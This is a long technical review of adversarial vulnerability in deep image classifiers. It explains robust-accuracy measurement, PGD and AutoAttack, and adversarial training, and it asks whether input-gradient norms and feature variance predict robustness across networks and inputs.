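# Feature variance and input-gradient norm as explanations of adversarial vulnerability in deep classifiers

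## Adversarial examples, robust accuracy and what an explanation must show

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Deep neural networks do this well on ordinary pictures but very badly on deliberately altered ones. A change that most people would not notice can turn a confident right answer into a confident wrong one. Researchers have studied this weakness for over a decade without agreeing on its cause. They often attribute it to two measurable properties of a network: how steeply its error rises as the input changes, and how widely its internal representations of images vary.

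Most deep classifiers have two parts. The feature extractor, which is nearly all of the network, turns the pixels into hundreds or thousands of numbers called features. A single linear layer then computes a weighted sum of the features for each class, called a logit. The class with the largest logit is the network's prediction. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. The cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of error in training, is minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability.

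A classifier with three classes, cat, dog and frog, might give a picture of a cat logits of 4, 1 and 0. Softmax then gives the cat about 94%, and the loss is 0.07. If a change to the picture moves the logits to 2, 2.3 and 0, the cat gets 40%, the dog gets 54%, the loss rises to 0.91 and the classifier wrongly answers "dog". An attack succeeds when it makes the logit margin (the true class's logit minus the largest other logit) negative, and here the margin has dropped from 3 to −0.3.

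An adversarial example is an input changed by a small perturbation, deliberately chosen to make the classifier err. "Small" is defined only relative to a norm, which measures the perturbation, and a perturbation budget, epsilon, which is the largest size allowed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) therefore treats both as part of the definition. The L-infinity norm of a perturbation is the largest absolute change to any single number in the input, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

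The standard test case is CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes such as horse, ship and truck. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 values, each between 0 and 255. The usual L-infinity budget is 8/255, which lets an attacker change each value by at most 8, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. That is only about 3% of the range, but the attacker can change all 3,072 values at once, each in the direction that does the most harm, and the effects add up.

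The usual L2 budget on the same pictures is 0.5, with colour values scaled from 0–255 to 0–1. Moving every value by the full 8/255 produces a perturbation of L2 length 1.74, more than three times that budget. But an L2 budget of 0.5 allows a single colour value to change by half its range, provided that nothing else changes. A claim that a network is robust therefore applies only to a particular norm and budget.

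Ordinary training gives almost no protection against perturbations of these sizes. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) tests a face classifier that labels 95.8% of its pictures correctly. Under an attack with a budget of 0.031, slightly below 8/255, the classifier labeled none of 1,024 pictures correctly.

The definition assumes that the altered picture still shows what it showed before, which is not always true at 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the pictures that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimated that roughly one perturbed picture in ten no longer fits its original label, so people would score only about 90% on this test. A perfect score is therefore probably not a sensible goal.

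### Measuring robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the field's main public leaderboard, that computing the true figure is intractable in general, because it would require checking every permitted perturbation of every input. An attack that finds an adversarial example proves that the network is not robust on that input, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is, since a better attack might have succeeded. Every robust accuracy measured by an attack is therefore an upper bound. Verification methods give a lower bound by proving for some inputs that no permitted perturbation changes the answer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both bounds for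 its networks, and the true robust accuracy lies between them.

The most common attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It takes a small step in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, given by the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then pulls the picture back inside the budget if necessary, and repeats. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around single pictures, found that the runs ended at very similar losses, and conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also found that accuracy falls as the attack takes more gradient steps. One CIFAR-10 network got 87.3% of clean pictures right, 56.1% after a single gradient step, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty.

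*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss based on a ratio of logit differences. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction. The fourth is a random search that uses no gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. RobustBench adopted AutoAttack for its leaderboard, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool there.

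Testing with a weak attack overstates robust accuracy, because inputs count as robust when the attack fails on them, even if a stronger attack would succeed. Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. For a defence by Mustafa and colleagues, robust accuracy fell from the reported 32.32% to 0.28%.

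Some of these failures have a simple cause. In a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, the probability on the correct class was so close to 1 that the loss gradient rounded to zero for almost every pixel value, so PGD had no direction to follow. Dividing all the logits by a constant made the attack work without changing any of the network's predictions. This is a case of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients are useless for finding them. Gradient-free attacks can also fail where gradient-based ones succeed. One of the privacy-oriented face classifiers in the 2026 tests had a robust accuracy of 88.8% under the gradient-free search alone, but below 1% under the gradient-based attacks and zero under the full set.

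Even AutoAttack is only a minimum standard for evaluating robustness. For one model with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, AutoAttack measured 18.50%, and Croce and colleagues reduced that to 7.40% just by restarting the random search thirty times. RobustBench now flags such cases. It also excludes some types of defence, including networks with zero gradients and networks that give random answers, because they tend to defeat the standard attacks without being much more robust.

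How much a PGD score overstates robust accuracy depends on the network. For the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry's group, AutoAttack lowered the reported score by only 3 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. Bartoldson and colleagues used a 40-step PGD for most of their own measurements because it typically gives a score about one point higher than AutoAttack. Ranking ordinary networks by PGD score is therefore probably fine, but a study that includes networks with masked gradients may end up explaining why the attack failed instead of why some networks are more robust.

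### Adversarial training

The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs perturbed during training to raise the loss. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as two nested problems. The inner problem is to search for the worst perturbation of each training picture within the budget, usually with a few steps of PGD. The outer problem is to adjust the network's weights to lower the loss on the resulting pictures.

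Adversarial training needs a reasonably good inner search and a large enough network. When Mądry and colleagues trained with single-step perturbations at a large budget, the networks became robust to those perturbations but had no robustness to PGD. Some small networks predicted the same class for every picture after adversarial training, although ordinary training of the same networks worked.

Adversarial training with a ten-step search takes about nine times as much computation per iteration as ordinary training, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. It also lowers accuracy on clean pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the networks on the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the robust networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean pictures. The 98 networks in that group had a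 mean robust accuracy of 53%, and the best reached 75.28%, with 93.6% on clean pictures. Robust classification is still far from solved on CIFAR-10, where ordinary classifiers score above 99% on clean pictures.

Adversarially trained networks can be much more robust on their training pictures than on new ones. The robust generalization gap is robust accuracy on training data minus robust accuracy on test data. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) trained 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks. Some withstood a ten-step PGD attack on every training picture, but none withstood it on more than 65% of the test set. A small gap does not prove that a network is robust, because a network that misclassifies every perturbed picture in both sets has a gap of zero.

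### Two candidates and three tests

Researchers have proposed many causes of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) lists the high dimension of images, overfitting, locally linear activation functions, and networks' reliance on patterns that predict the label well but that tiny changes can reverse. It also argues that some adversarial examples do not involve such patterns. If so, no single explanation covers all adversarial examples. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds two more proposed causes: inputs that lie close to a decision boundary, and networks whose outputs respond too strongly to their inputs.

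The input-gradient norm belongs to this last family. It is the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, usually averaged over a dataset. A large value means that a small change to the pixels can raise the loss a lot. The norm takes little computation and is easy to penalise during training. *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024) cites earlier studies in which such a penalty could improve robustness.

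Feature variance describes how widely the network's internal features spread within a class. If the features of one class scatter widely around their mean, or the means of different classes lie close together, some images should lie near the boundary between two classes even before an attack. The final layer also matters, because it determines how much the logits change when the features change. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) calls this the sensitivity of the classifier.

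Both ideas are plausible, so they need testing. If a quantity explains adversarial vulnerability well, networks with worse values of it should be less robust. Within one network, smaller perturbations should be enough to change the predicted class of inputs with worse values. Changing the quantity alone should also change robust accuracy.

A quantity that passes one of three tests, comparing the robustness of networks, ranking images by vulnerability within a network, or causing vulnerability, may still fail the others. Its average over a dataset can separate a robust network from a fragile one even if its values on individual images don't show which are at risk. It can also rank images correctly within every network but have a different scale in each, which makes its values incomparable between networks. Either kind of ranking can be perfect even if the quantity does not cause vulnerability.

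Research on ordinary generalization, meaning accuracy on new, unperturbed data, ran into these problems earlier. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) argued that a measure should be trusted only after tests on many models of realistic size, and warned that a correlation need not be causal. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) went further and required a measure to predict well across the whole range of experimental settings, not just on average. It compared 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments, and none reliably predicted the effect of making a network wider or deeper.

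The main threat to a ranking of models is confounding, where a third factor, usually the training method, drives both the quantity and the robustness. An adversarially trained network will be far more robust than an ordinarily trained one with the same architecture. It will also be smoother, both in its output and in its intermediate layers, as Croce and colleagues found in their collection. This suggests a smaller input-gradient norm and features that change less when the pixels do. But most of the L-infinity-robust networks in the collection were also underconfident and less accurate on clean images. Any of these differences would correlate with robustness across models.

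Clean accuracy shows how misleading such a plot can be. Adversarially trained networks tend to have lower clean accuracy and higher robust accuracy than ordinarily trained ones, but nobody concludes that lowering a network's clean accuracy would make it more robust. Among the robust networks alone, higher clean accuracy goes with higher robust accuracy. In Bunzel's figures, the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.65% clean accuracy, compared with 87.49% for all 98. This is presumably partly because extra training data, another confounder, improves both scores. When a trend within groups reverses once the groups are pooled, statisticians call it Simpson's paradox.

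Kim and colleagues worried about the same paradox. They varied eight training choices, including the architecture, the training method and the use of extra data, and computed rank correlations with one choice held fixed at a time. This improves on pooling everything, but when only the training method is held fixed, the other seven choices can still confound the result.

Intervention is the stronger test, but it makes it harder to isolate the effect of one property. A penalty on the input-gradient norm changes the network's weights, which may also change its confidence, clean accuracy and features. Artificial settings give more control. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) used synthetic data to study networks that pack more concepts into a layer than it has dimensions, and concluded that such packing is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability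 but not necessary. We should probably expect, at most, to find that the input-gradient norm or feature variance is likewise one real cause among several.

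## How the input gradient enters the first-order account of vulnerability

The argument that large input gradients make a classifier vulnerable relies on the fact that the loss changes almost linearly with the pixels close to a given image. The slope at that image is therefore enough to estimate how much a small perturbation can increase the loss. The estimate is "first-order" because it uses the slope and ignores how the slope changes.

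### From the gradient to the rise in loss

Let L(x) be the loss on a picture x with its correct label, and let g be the gradient of L at x. On a CIFAR-10 picture, g is a list of 3,072 slopes, one for each colour value. If an attacker adds a perturbation δ, Taylor's approximation gives

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d,

where d is the number of input values. The attacker wants the sum to be as large as the budget allows.

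An L-infinity budget of ε lets each δᵢ vary independently between −ε and ε. The attacker therefore picks +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. Each term then contributes ε|gᵢ|, and the total is ε times the L1 norm of g. The fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, uses exactly this perturbation. With an L2 budget, the best perturbation points along g, and the loss rises by ε times the L2 norm of g.

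Zhao derives both cases from Hölder's inequality, which pairs each norm on the perturbation with a dual norm on the gradient. The dual of the Lp norm is the Lq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so the dual of L-infinity is L1, and L2 is its own dual. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) state that, to first order, the strongest attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the gradient.

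Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs, its loss on one cat picture is 0.05, and each of the 3,072 slopes has size 0.0024, some positive and some negative. Changing one colour value by 8/255 changes the loss by less than 0.0001. Changing all of them by that amount, each in the direction that raises the loss, adds 0.23, which brings the loss to more than five times its original value. Random noise of the same size typically changes the loss by only 0.004, because about half of its changes lower the loss and offset most of the increase from the others. This effect is smaller than the attack's by a factor of about 55, the square root of 3,072.

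### Which gradient

Writers on robustness use "the gradient" for several different things.

| Quantity | Definition | Drawback as a measure of vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Loss gradient | Slopes of the loss at x | Depends on the network's confidence as well as on how steep its logits are |
| Logit gradient | Slopes of one class's logit at x | Ignores what the other logits do |
| Margin gradient | Slopes of the true class's logit minus one rival's | Covers one rival at a time |
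| Jacobian | All the logit gradients in one matrix, 10 by 3,072 on CIFAR-10 | Includes changes that affect no margin |
| Local Lipschitz constant | Largest dual norm of a gradient anywhere in a region around x | Hard to compute for a deep network |

A classifier can have large logit gradients without being vulnerable. If we add the same steep function of the image to every logit, each logit gradient and the Jacobian change, but the softmax probabilities and the predicted class stay the same. The prediction depends only on differences between logits, so the margin gradient is the most direct of these measures at a single point.

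Simon-Gabriel and colleagues write the loss gradient as a sum of margin gradients, one for each wrong class, each weighted by the probability that the network gives that class. With only cats and dogs, the loss gradient is the margin gradient times the probability of "dog", apart from its sign. A confident network can therefore have a flat loss and steep logits at the same picture. A loss of 0.05 corresponds to a logit margin of 3 and a dog probability of about 4.7%, so the slopes of the margin in the example are about 0.05 each, some twenty times steeper than the slopes of the loss.

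### The distance to the decision boundary

The predicted class changes when the logit margin reaches zero. To first order, an attack of size ε can lower the margin by ε times the dual norm of its gradient. Setting that equal to the margin itself gives an estimate of the input margin, the distance from the picture to the nearest decision boundary:

input margin ≈ logit margin ÷ dual norm of the margin gradient.

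With several rival classes, the estimate is the smallest of these ratios, which may not come from the class with the second-largest logit. In the example, the L1 norm of the margin gradient is 154, so the L-infinity input margin is 3/154, or about 5/255, and an attack at the standard budget of 8/255 should succeed. The L2 norm is 2.8, so the estimated L2 distance to the boundary is about 1.1. That is more than twice the standard budget of 0.5, so an L2 attack within that budget should fail.

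The estimate depends on the logit margin as well as the gradient. A second picture with the same gradient but a logit margin of 0.3 would change class after a shift of half a colour level per value. A network with half the gradient norm of another is no more robust if its logit margins are also half as large. Ranking networks or pictures by gradient norm alone therefore works only to the extent that their logit margins are similar or happen to vary in step with the gradients.

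*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) bases an attack on this ratio. For a linear classifier the ratio is exact, and one step reaches the boundary. For a deep network, the algorithm moves to the estimated boundary, recalculates the logits and gradients there, and repeats until the class changes. This doesn't guarantee the smallest possible perturbation. For one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's L2 norm, against 12% for the fast gradient sign method. Taking several steps doesn't explain the whole gap, because the sign method used a single perturbation size for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, and its perturbations suit the L-infinity norm better than the L2 norm used for the comparison.

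The first-order estimate can also overstate the distance to the boundary, since the slope may get steeper on the way there. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, avoided this by using the steepest margin gradient anywhere in a ball around x instead of the gradient at x. The change in margin along a straight path cannot exceed the steepest slope times the length of the path, so the ratio becomes a guarantee for perturbations that stay inside the ball. If the L1 norm in the example rises to 200 somewhere within 8/255 of the picture, the guaranteed distance is 3.8/255, compared with the estimate of 5/255.

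That steepest slope is the local Lipschitz constant of the margin. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) uses the same ratio as a lower bound on the smallest successful perturbation, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a version with a single constant for all the outputs. Hein and Andriushchenko argue against using one constant for the whole input space. An ideal robust classifier is nearly flat across large regions and changes sharply between them, so a global constant reflects only the sharp transitions. In their experiments with one-hidden-layer networks, the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. The computation required for the local bounds rises quickly with depth.

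### Why the gradient grows with the size of the input

This does not explain why trained networks have large gradients. Some theories attribute vulnerability to the data, since images spread evenly through a high-dimensional space would almost all lie near a boundary. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues doubted this because neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises, and higher resolution should make classification easier. They studied the networks instead, starting with their random weights before training.

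Engineers usually draw the initial weights of an output unit connected to all d input values with a variance of 1/d, which keeps the size of the output steady as d changes. A typical weight then has size 1/√d. An L-infinity attack can shift every input value by up to ε, with signs that make the effects add up, so it can move the output by about ε × d × 1/√d, which is ε√d. Enlarging a picture from 32 by 32 to 256 by 256 pixels multiplies d by 64 and the effect of the attack by 8. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier predicted growth in proportion to d, but they had not allowed for the weights getting smaller as d grows.

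Two theorems in the paper extend this to deep networks. Theorem 4 covers fully connected networks with ReLU activations, which pass positive values on and turn negative ones into zero. Theorem 5 covers feedforward networks more generally, including convolutional ones. Both rest on five assumptions:

- Each ReLU blocks half of its inputs, independently of the weights.
- The units form layers, and a path from input to output crosses each layer at most once.
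- Every weight has mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit.
- Weights in different layers are independent.
- Different weights at the same unit are uncorrelated.

The full conclusion of Theorem 5 also requires every input value to have the same pattern of connections to the output. Convolutional networks satisfy this except near the edges of the image.

In the proof, the slope of a logit with respect to one pixel is a sum over all unblocked paths between them, and each path contributes the product of its weights. When we square this sum and average over the random weights, the cross-terms vanish. Each unit on a path then contributes a factor of 2 divided by its number of inputs, times one half for the chance that its ReLU is open. The number of paths cancels all of these factors except the input layer's, which leaves 1/d. The typical slope is therefore 1/√d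 at any depth and width, and the L1 norm of the gradient grows as √d.

For L2 attacks, vulnerability grows as √d only because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues let the L2 budget grow as √d, which keeps the change per pixel constant. In these theorems, the L2 norm of the gradient does not depend on d, so vulnerability does not grow with d if the L2 budget is fixed.

The theorems strictly apply only to untrained networks, and they leave out residual connections, the shortcuts around layers in many modern networks. Average pooling, which replaces a small block of values with their mean, also breaks the assumption about weights and should shrink the gradients. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20 networks per design. Average pooling made the trained networks more robust than the alternatives did, but by less than the theory predicted, and their gradients were about ten times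 larger than at initialization.

### The CIFAR-10 experiments

The same first-order reasoning shows that two defences, small-step adversarial augmentation and a penalty on the gradient norm, are approximately equivalent. Suppose we train on the average of the losses on a clean picture and on the same picture after a one-step attack. To first order, the attacked loss is L(x) plus ε times the dual norm of g, so the average is L(x) plus ε/2 times that norm. The penalty is on the L1 norm for L-infinity attacks. For L2 attacks, it matches double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve ordinary generalization.

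To check this, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10. They used L1 and L2 gradient penalties, one-step L-infinity and L2 augmentation, seven-step PGD training, and Hein and Andriushchenko's penalty on differences between logit gradients, each at a range of strengths. They then attacked every network with PGD and measured its vulnerability as the share of images whose predicted class the attack could change.

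Vulnerability rose with the average gradient norm along nearly the same curve for all the networks, whichever method had produced them. Each gradient penalty gave almost the same results as the matching form of augmentation. The L1 and L2 norms were nearly proportional across the networks, so penalising one also lowered the other. Other attacks, including DeepFool, gave different levels of vulnerability but curves of the same shape.

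This is good evidence that the first-order account works in the range tested, but that range is narrow. The networks shared an architecture and differed mainly in how strongly training had suppressed the gradient, so the results don't show whether the gradient norm would rank networks by vulnerability when they differ in other ways. Larger studies across models have since examined that question. The perturbation budget was also only 0.5% of the pixel range, or 1.3/255, about a sixth of the usual 8/255.

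In a second experiment, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the effect of input size by enlarging CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side. They did this by copying pixels, which adds input values but no information. They trained one network for each combination of image size and PGD training strength, all with the same number of parameters. The perturbation budget was 0.08% of the pixel range, or a fifth of one colour level, which is too small a change for an 8-bit image file to store.

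Test accuracy was the same at every size, but the average L1 gradient norm grew in proportion to √d even after training, and vulnerability rose with it. Stronger PGD training slowed this growth and eventually removed it, at roughly the strength where accuracy began to fall. The data did not force the growth, because a network that averaged each block of copied pixels would have been as robust on the large pictures as on the small ones, but ordinary training did not find such a solution. The dependence on size also appeared with real high-resolution photographs in 12 classes, which the researchers shrank instead of enlarging. On these photographs, PGD training gave a better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability at full resolution than at reduced sizes.

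After about 50 passes through the training data, the average gradient norm kept falling on training pictures and stopped depending on their size, but on test pictures it rose and still grew as √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that, away from the training points, networks return to something like their initial slopes. Confidence may also contribute. As a network assigns higher probability to the right answers on its training set, the probabilities of the wrong classes approach zero, which flattens the loss even if the logits remain steep. On a test picture that the network gets confidently wrong, the loss gradient keeps nearly the full steepness of the logits. Either way, a gradient norm measured on training data can be much smaller than the norm on new pictures.

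### Input size in newer work

In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) study two-class convolutional networks with random weights, where the sign of the output decides the class. They show that, for a fixed input, one gradient step flips the sign with probability at least 95%. For typical inputs, the L2 length of the step is of order ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the L2 length of the input. This is the smallest possible distance up to a constant factor, because even a random linear classifier needs a perturbation of that order.

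The proof uses the input-margin estimate and bounds its error. It shows that, with high probability, the output at x has size at most a, the gradient there has an L2 norm of at least C, and the gradient changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The slope therefore stays at least 2C/3 over that distance. Following the gradient for a length of 2a/C moves the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign must flip. The proof requires a fixed number of layers, widths that don't grow much from one layer to the next, and a smooth activation function, which rules out ReLU.

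*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) had already covered random ReLU networks of any width without using gradients. If we rotate an input in every possible way, a random network gives positive outputs on a sizeable share of the rotated copies and negative outputs on another. In high dimensions, nearly every point lies close to any set that large. This argument proves that a small perturbation that changes the output's sign exists, but gives no method for finding it. It also shows that theory can establish vulnerability without relying on a large gradient, at least for untrained networks.

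In *The Role of Input Dimensionality*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) report the broadest recent test on trained networks. They shrank three sets of high-resolution images to between 64 and 400 pixels per side and trained 192 networks across four architectures, with and without defences. For each network, they found the mean squared change per input value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Among the most robust networks at each size, this figure fell by a factor of about 6 to more than 20 from the smallest images to the largest.

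These numbers can be compared with the random-network results. If the L2 distance to the boundary did not depend on image size, the mean squared change would fall 39-fold, because the larger images have 39 times as many values. The measured falls vary widely around that figure. For a ResNet-50 (a standard convolutional network with residual connections) trained without a defence, the figures of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues imply a fall of about 8-fold on food photographs and about 130-fold on AI-generated images. The direction agrees with the first-order account, but the same architecture at the same sizes gave very different results on different data, so initialization alone can't explain the results.

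Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also found that each class of images fills a rapidly shrinking share of the input space as resolution rises. This violates the assumptions behind theories that attribute vulnerability to geometry alone, and the researchers leave open whether the data or the architecture is mainly responsible. They measured distances, not gradients, so the boundary may have moved closer because the logits became steeper or because the logit margins shrank.

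### How far the assumptions hold

The first-order account assumes that the perturbation budget is small enough for the slope of the loss to stay roughly constant. This assumption was already doubtful at a budget of 0.08% of the pixel range, where Simon-Gabriel and colleagues report that gradients at the original images were on average only half as large as those at surrounding points. The real rise in loss was therefore about twice the first-order estimate. The usual budget of 8/255 is 39 times larger, and how much the slope changes over that distance depends on the curvature of the network.

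The loss would be nonlinear in the input even if the logits were linear. In the cat-and-dog example, an attack at 8/255 lowers the logit margin from 3 to −1.8. This raises the loss to about 2, but the first-order estimate from the loss gradient is 0.28. With two classes, the network makes a mistake once the loss passes 0.69. The loss gradient therefore wrongly predicts that the network will still classify the picture correctly, while the margin gradient predicts the mistake.

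The loss must also be differentiable. The kinks in ReLU networks matter little for calculating the gradient, which exists almost everywhere, but they complicate proofs, so Hein and Andriushchenko used a smooth approximation of ReLU. Defences that mask gradients are a more serious problem. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues reply that Athalye and colleagues broke the leading defences of this kind by attacking through differentiable approximations of them. That makes it reasonable to study differentiable networks, but the masked network's own gradient norm can be near zero even when the network is vulnerable.

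Finally, the account uses a rise in loss as a proxy for misclassification. In the experiments on enlarged images, the test loss began to rise after about 40 epochs, while the error rate kept falling. Vulnerability rose with the test loss, and stopping training when that loss was lowest produced networks that were slightly less accurate but clearly less vulnerable. Throughout training, the gradient norm tracked how much attacks increased the loss, but the relation between that increase and the drop in accuracy changed. Two networks, or one network at two stages of training, can therefore have the same average gradient norm but lose different amounts of accuracy under the same attack.

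## Whether the gradient norm predicts robustness across models and inputs

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a single curve relating the gradient norm to vulnerability, but only among very similar networks. Networks used in practice differ in architecture, size, training data and training method, all of which can affect robustness. The gradient norm is a good way to compare them only if its relation to robustness holds despite those differences.

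### Robust accuracy across 1,344 networks

Kim and colleagues built their 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks by combining three architectures (a ResNet-18 and two much wider residual networks) with four training methods: ordinary training, the adversarial training of Mądry's group, and two variants of it, TRADES and MART. They also varied the number of attack steps during training (1 or 10), the optimizer, the batch size, and the use of data augmentation, extra data and early stopping. Because ordinary training has no attack steps to vary, only 192 of the networks were trained that way, and the other 1,152 were trained adversarially.

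For each network, Kim and colleagues averaged the L2 norm of the loss gradient over the training pictures, then measured robust accuracy with ten-step PGD at a budget of 8/255. The dual norm for this attack is L1, but the two norms were nearly proportional in the networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, so using L2 instead probably matters little. Using training pictures matters more, because a network's gradients can be much smaller on them than on new pictures. Kim and colleagues used them because researchers who study generalization try to predict performance on new data from quantities computed on the training set.

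Their statistic is Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which compares every pair of networks. Ignoring ties, τ is the share of pairs in which the network with the larger gradient norm also has the higher robust accuracy, minus the share in which it has the lower. It ranges from −1 to 1 and would be about 0 for a measure unrelated to robustness.

The τ between gradient norm on clean images and robust accuracy on the test set was −0.17. The first-order account predicts a negative sign, but the relation is weak. If we pick two of these networks at random and guess that the one with the smaller gradient norm is more robust, we will be right a little over 58% of the time.

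| Measure, averaged over training pictures | τ with robust accuracy on test data | τ with the robust generalization gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm at clean pictures | −0.17 | −0.42 |
| Gradient norm at PGD-perturbed pictures | −0.38 | −0.34 |
| Local Lipschitz constant | −0.40 | −0.23 |
| Cross-entropy loss on PGD-perturbed pictures | −0.58 | −0.78 |

The gradient at perturbed pictures predicts robust accuracy better than the gradient at unperturbed ones. This would make sense if many of the networks were nearly flat at the training pictures but steeper a short distance away.

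Even the weak overall relation may be largely due to one training choice, the number of attack steps. Kim and colleagues found an average τ of only 0.04 between the gradient norm and robust accuracy among networks trained with the same number of steps. When only the number of steps varied, the average was −0.74. Single-step adversarial training sometimes fails completely, so this comparison probably includes many pairs in which one network is robust and the other is not.

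They also fitted regressions to the more robust networks, those with an average cross-entropy of at most 1.5 on perturbed training images. Each regression used that cross-entropy and one other measure. Cross-entropy and the gradient norm together explained only 9% of the variance in robust accuracy (R² = 0.09), but 91% of the variance in the robust generalization gap. Most of that 91% came from the cross-entropy, which explained up to 86% without the gradient norm.

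### Why a larger gradient norm goes with a smaller gap

The τ of −0.42 between the gradient norm and the gap means that in about 71% of pairs, the network with the larger gradient norm had the smaller gap. This can be misread as evidence against the first-order account, because a small gap sounds desirable and a large gradient does not.

Suppose one network withstands attack on 95% of its training pictures and 50% of test pictures, and a second on 60% and 52%. The gaps between training and test robustness are 45 and 8 points, and they differ mainly because the first network is more robust on training pictures. If the first network also has the smaller gradient norm on its training pictures, the pair contributes to the negative correlation between gradient norm and gap, even though the two networks are almost equally robust on test pictures.

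The negative correlation got stronger when Kim and colleagues kept only the more robust networks, with τ going from −0.42 to −0.63. This rules out the possibility that completely fragile networks produced the whole pattern, which they could have done if they had large gradients, because their gap is zero.

Overfitting is a more plausible explanation. A network that has fitted its perturbed training pictures very closely is confident on them, which flattens the loss there but not necessarily at new pictures. On this reading, a small gradient norm on training data and a large gap are both partly symptoms of overfitting. The networks with the lowest loss on perturbed training pictures had the largest gaps (−0.78 in the table), which fits this explanation.

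The correlations don't establish this interpretation, which also seems incomplete. Kim and colleagues grouped the networks by their cross-entropy on perturbed training pictures, in bins 0.1 wide. Within those groups, the gradient norm still had an average τ of −0.35 with the gap, the strongest correlation of all their measures, while cross-entropy on clean pictures had almost none (0.03). The gradient norm therefore carries some information about the gap that the average loss does not. In their fitted formula for the more robust networks, a gradient norm 0.01 higher goes with a gap about 5 points smaller at equal cross-entropy.

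Kim and colleagues then tested their measures on more than 100 networks from RobustBench, covering CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the much larger, 1,000-class ImageNet. These included transformers, which use attention in place of most or all convolutions, and networks trained on artificially generated images. The gradient norm again predicted the gap on all three datasets. This is good evidence that the relation isn't limited to residual networks on CIFAR-10, but because the relation is with the gap, it doesn't show that gradient norms could reproduce the leaderboard's order.

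Using PGD instead of AutoAttack probably did not affect the result much. Kim and colleagues recomputed the gap with AutoAttack for 30 of the CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard, and the PGD and AutoAttack gaps had a nearly linear relationship for all but two networks. They estimated that running AutoAttack on all their own networks would have taken at least a year on six GPUs.

### Searching the neighbourhood of a picture

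The local Lipschitz constant, which depends on the slopes around an image as well as the slope at it, correlated clearly more strongly with robust accuracy in the same test (τ = −0.40). Kim and colleagues estimated it by using PGD to find the point within the budget where the outputs had changed most relative to the distance moved. The stronger correlation is less surprising given that this estimate is itself the result of an attack, one that aims to change the outputs instead of causing a wrong answer. It also takes about as much computation as an attack, so it is less attractive as a shortcut.

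Croce and colleagues had earlier estimated a similar constant for networks on RobustBench, using 256 images and searching over pairs of points within 8/255 of each image. They plotted it against robust accuracy for L-infinity-robust networks of various architectures and reported a clear relationship. They gave no correlation coefficient, so we can't tell whether the relationship is stronger than the correlation of −0.40 that Kim and colleagues reported.

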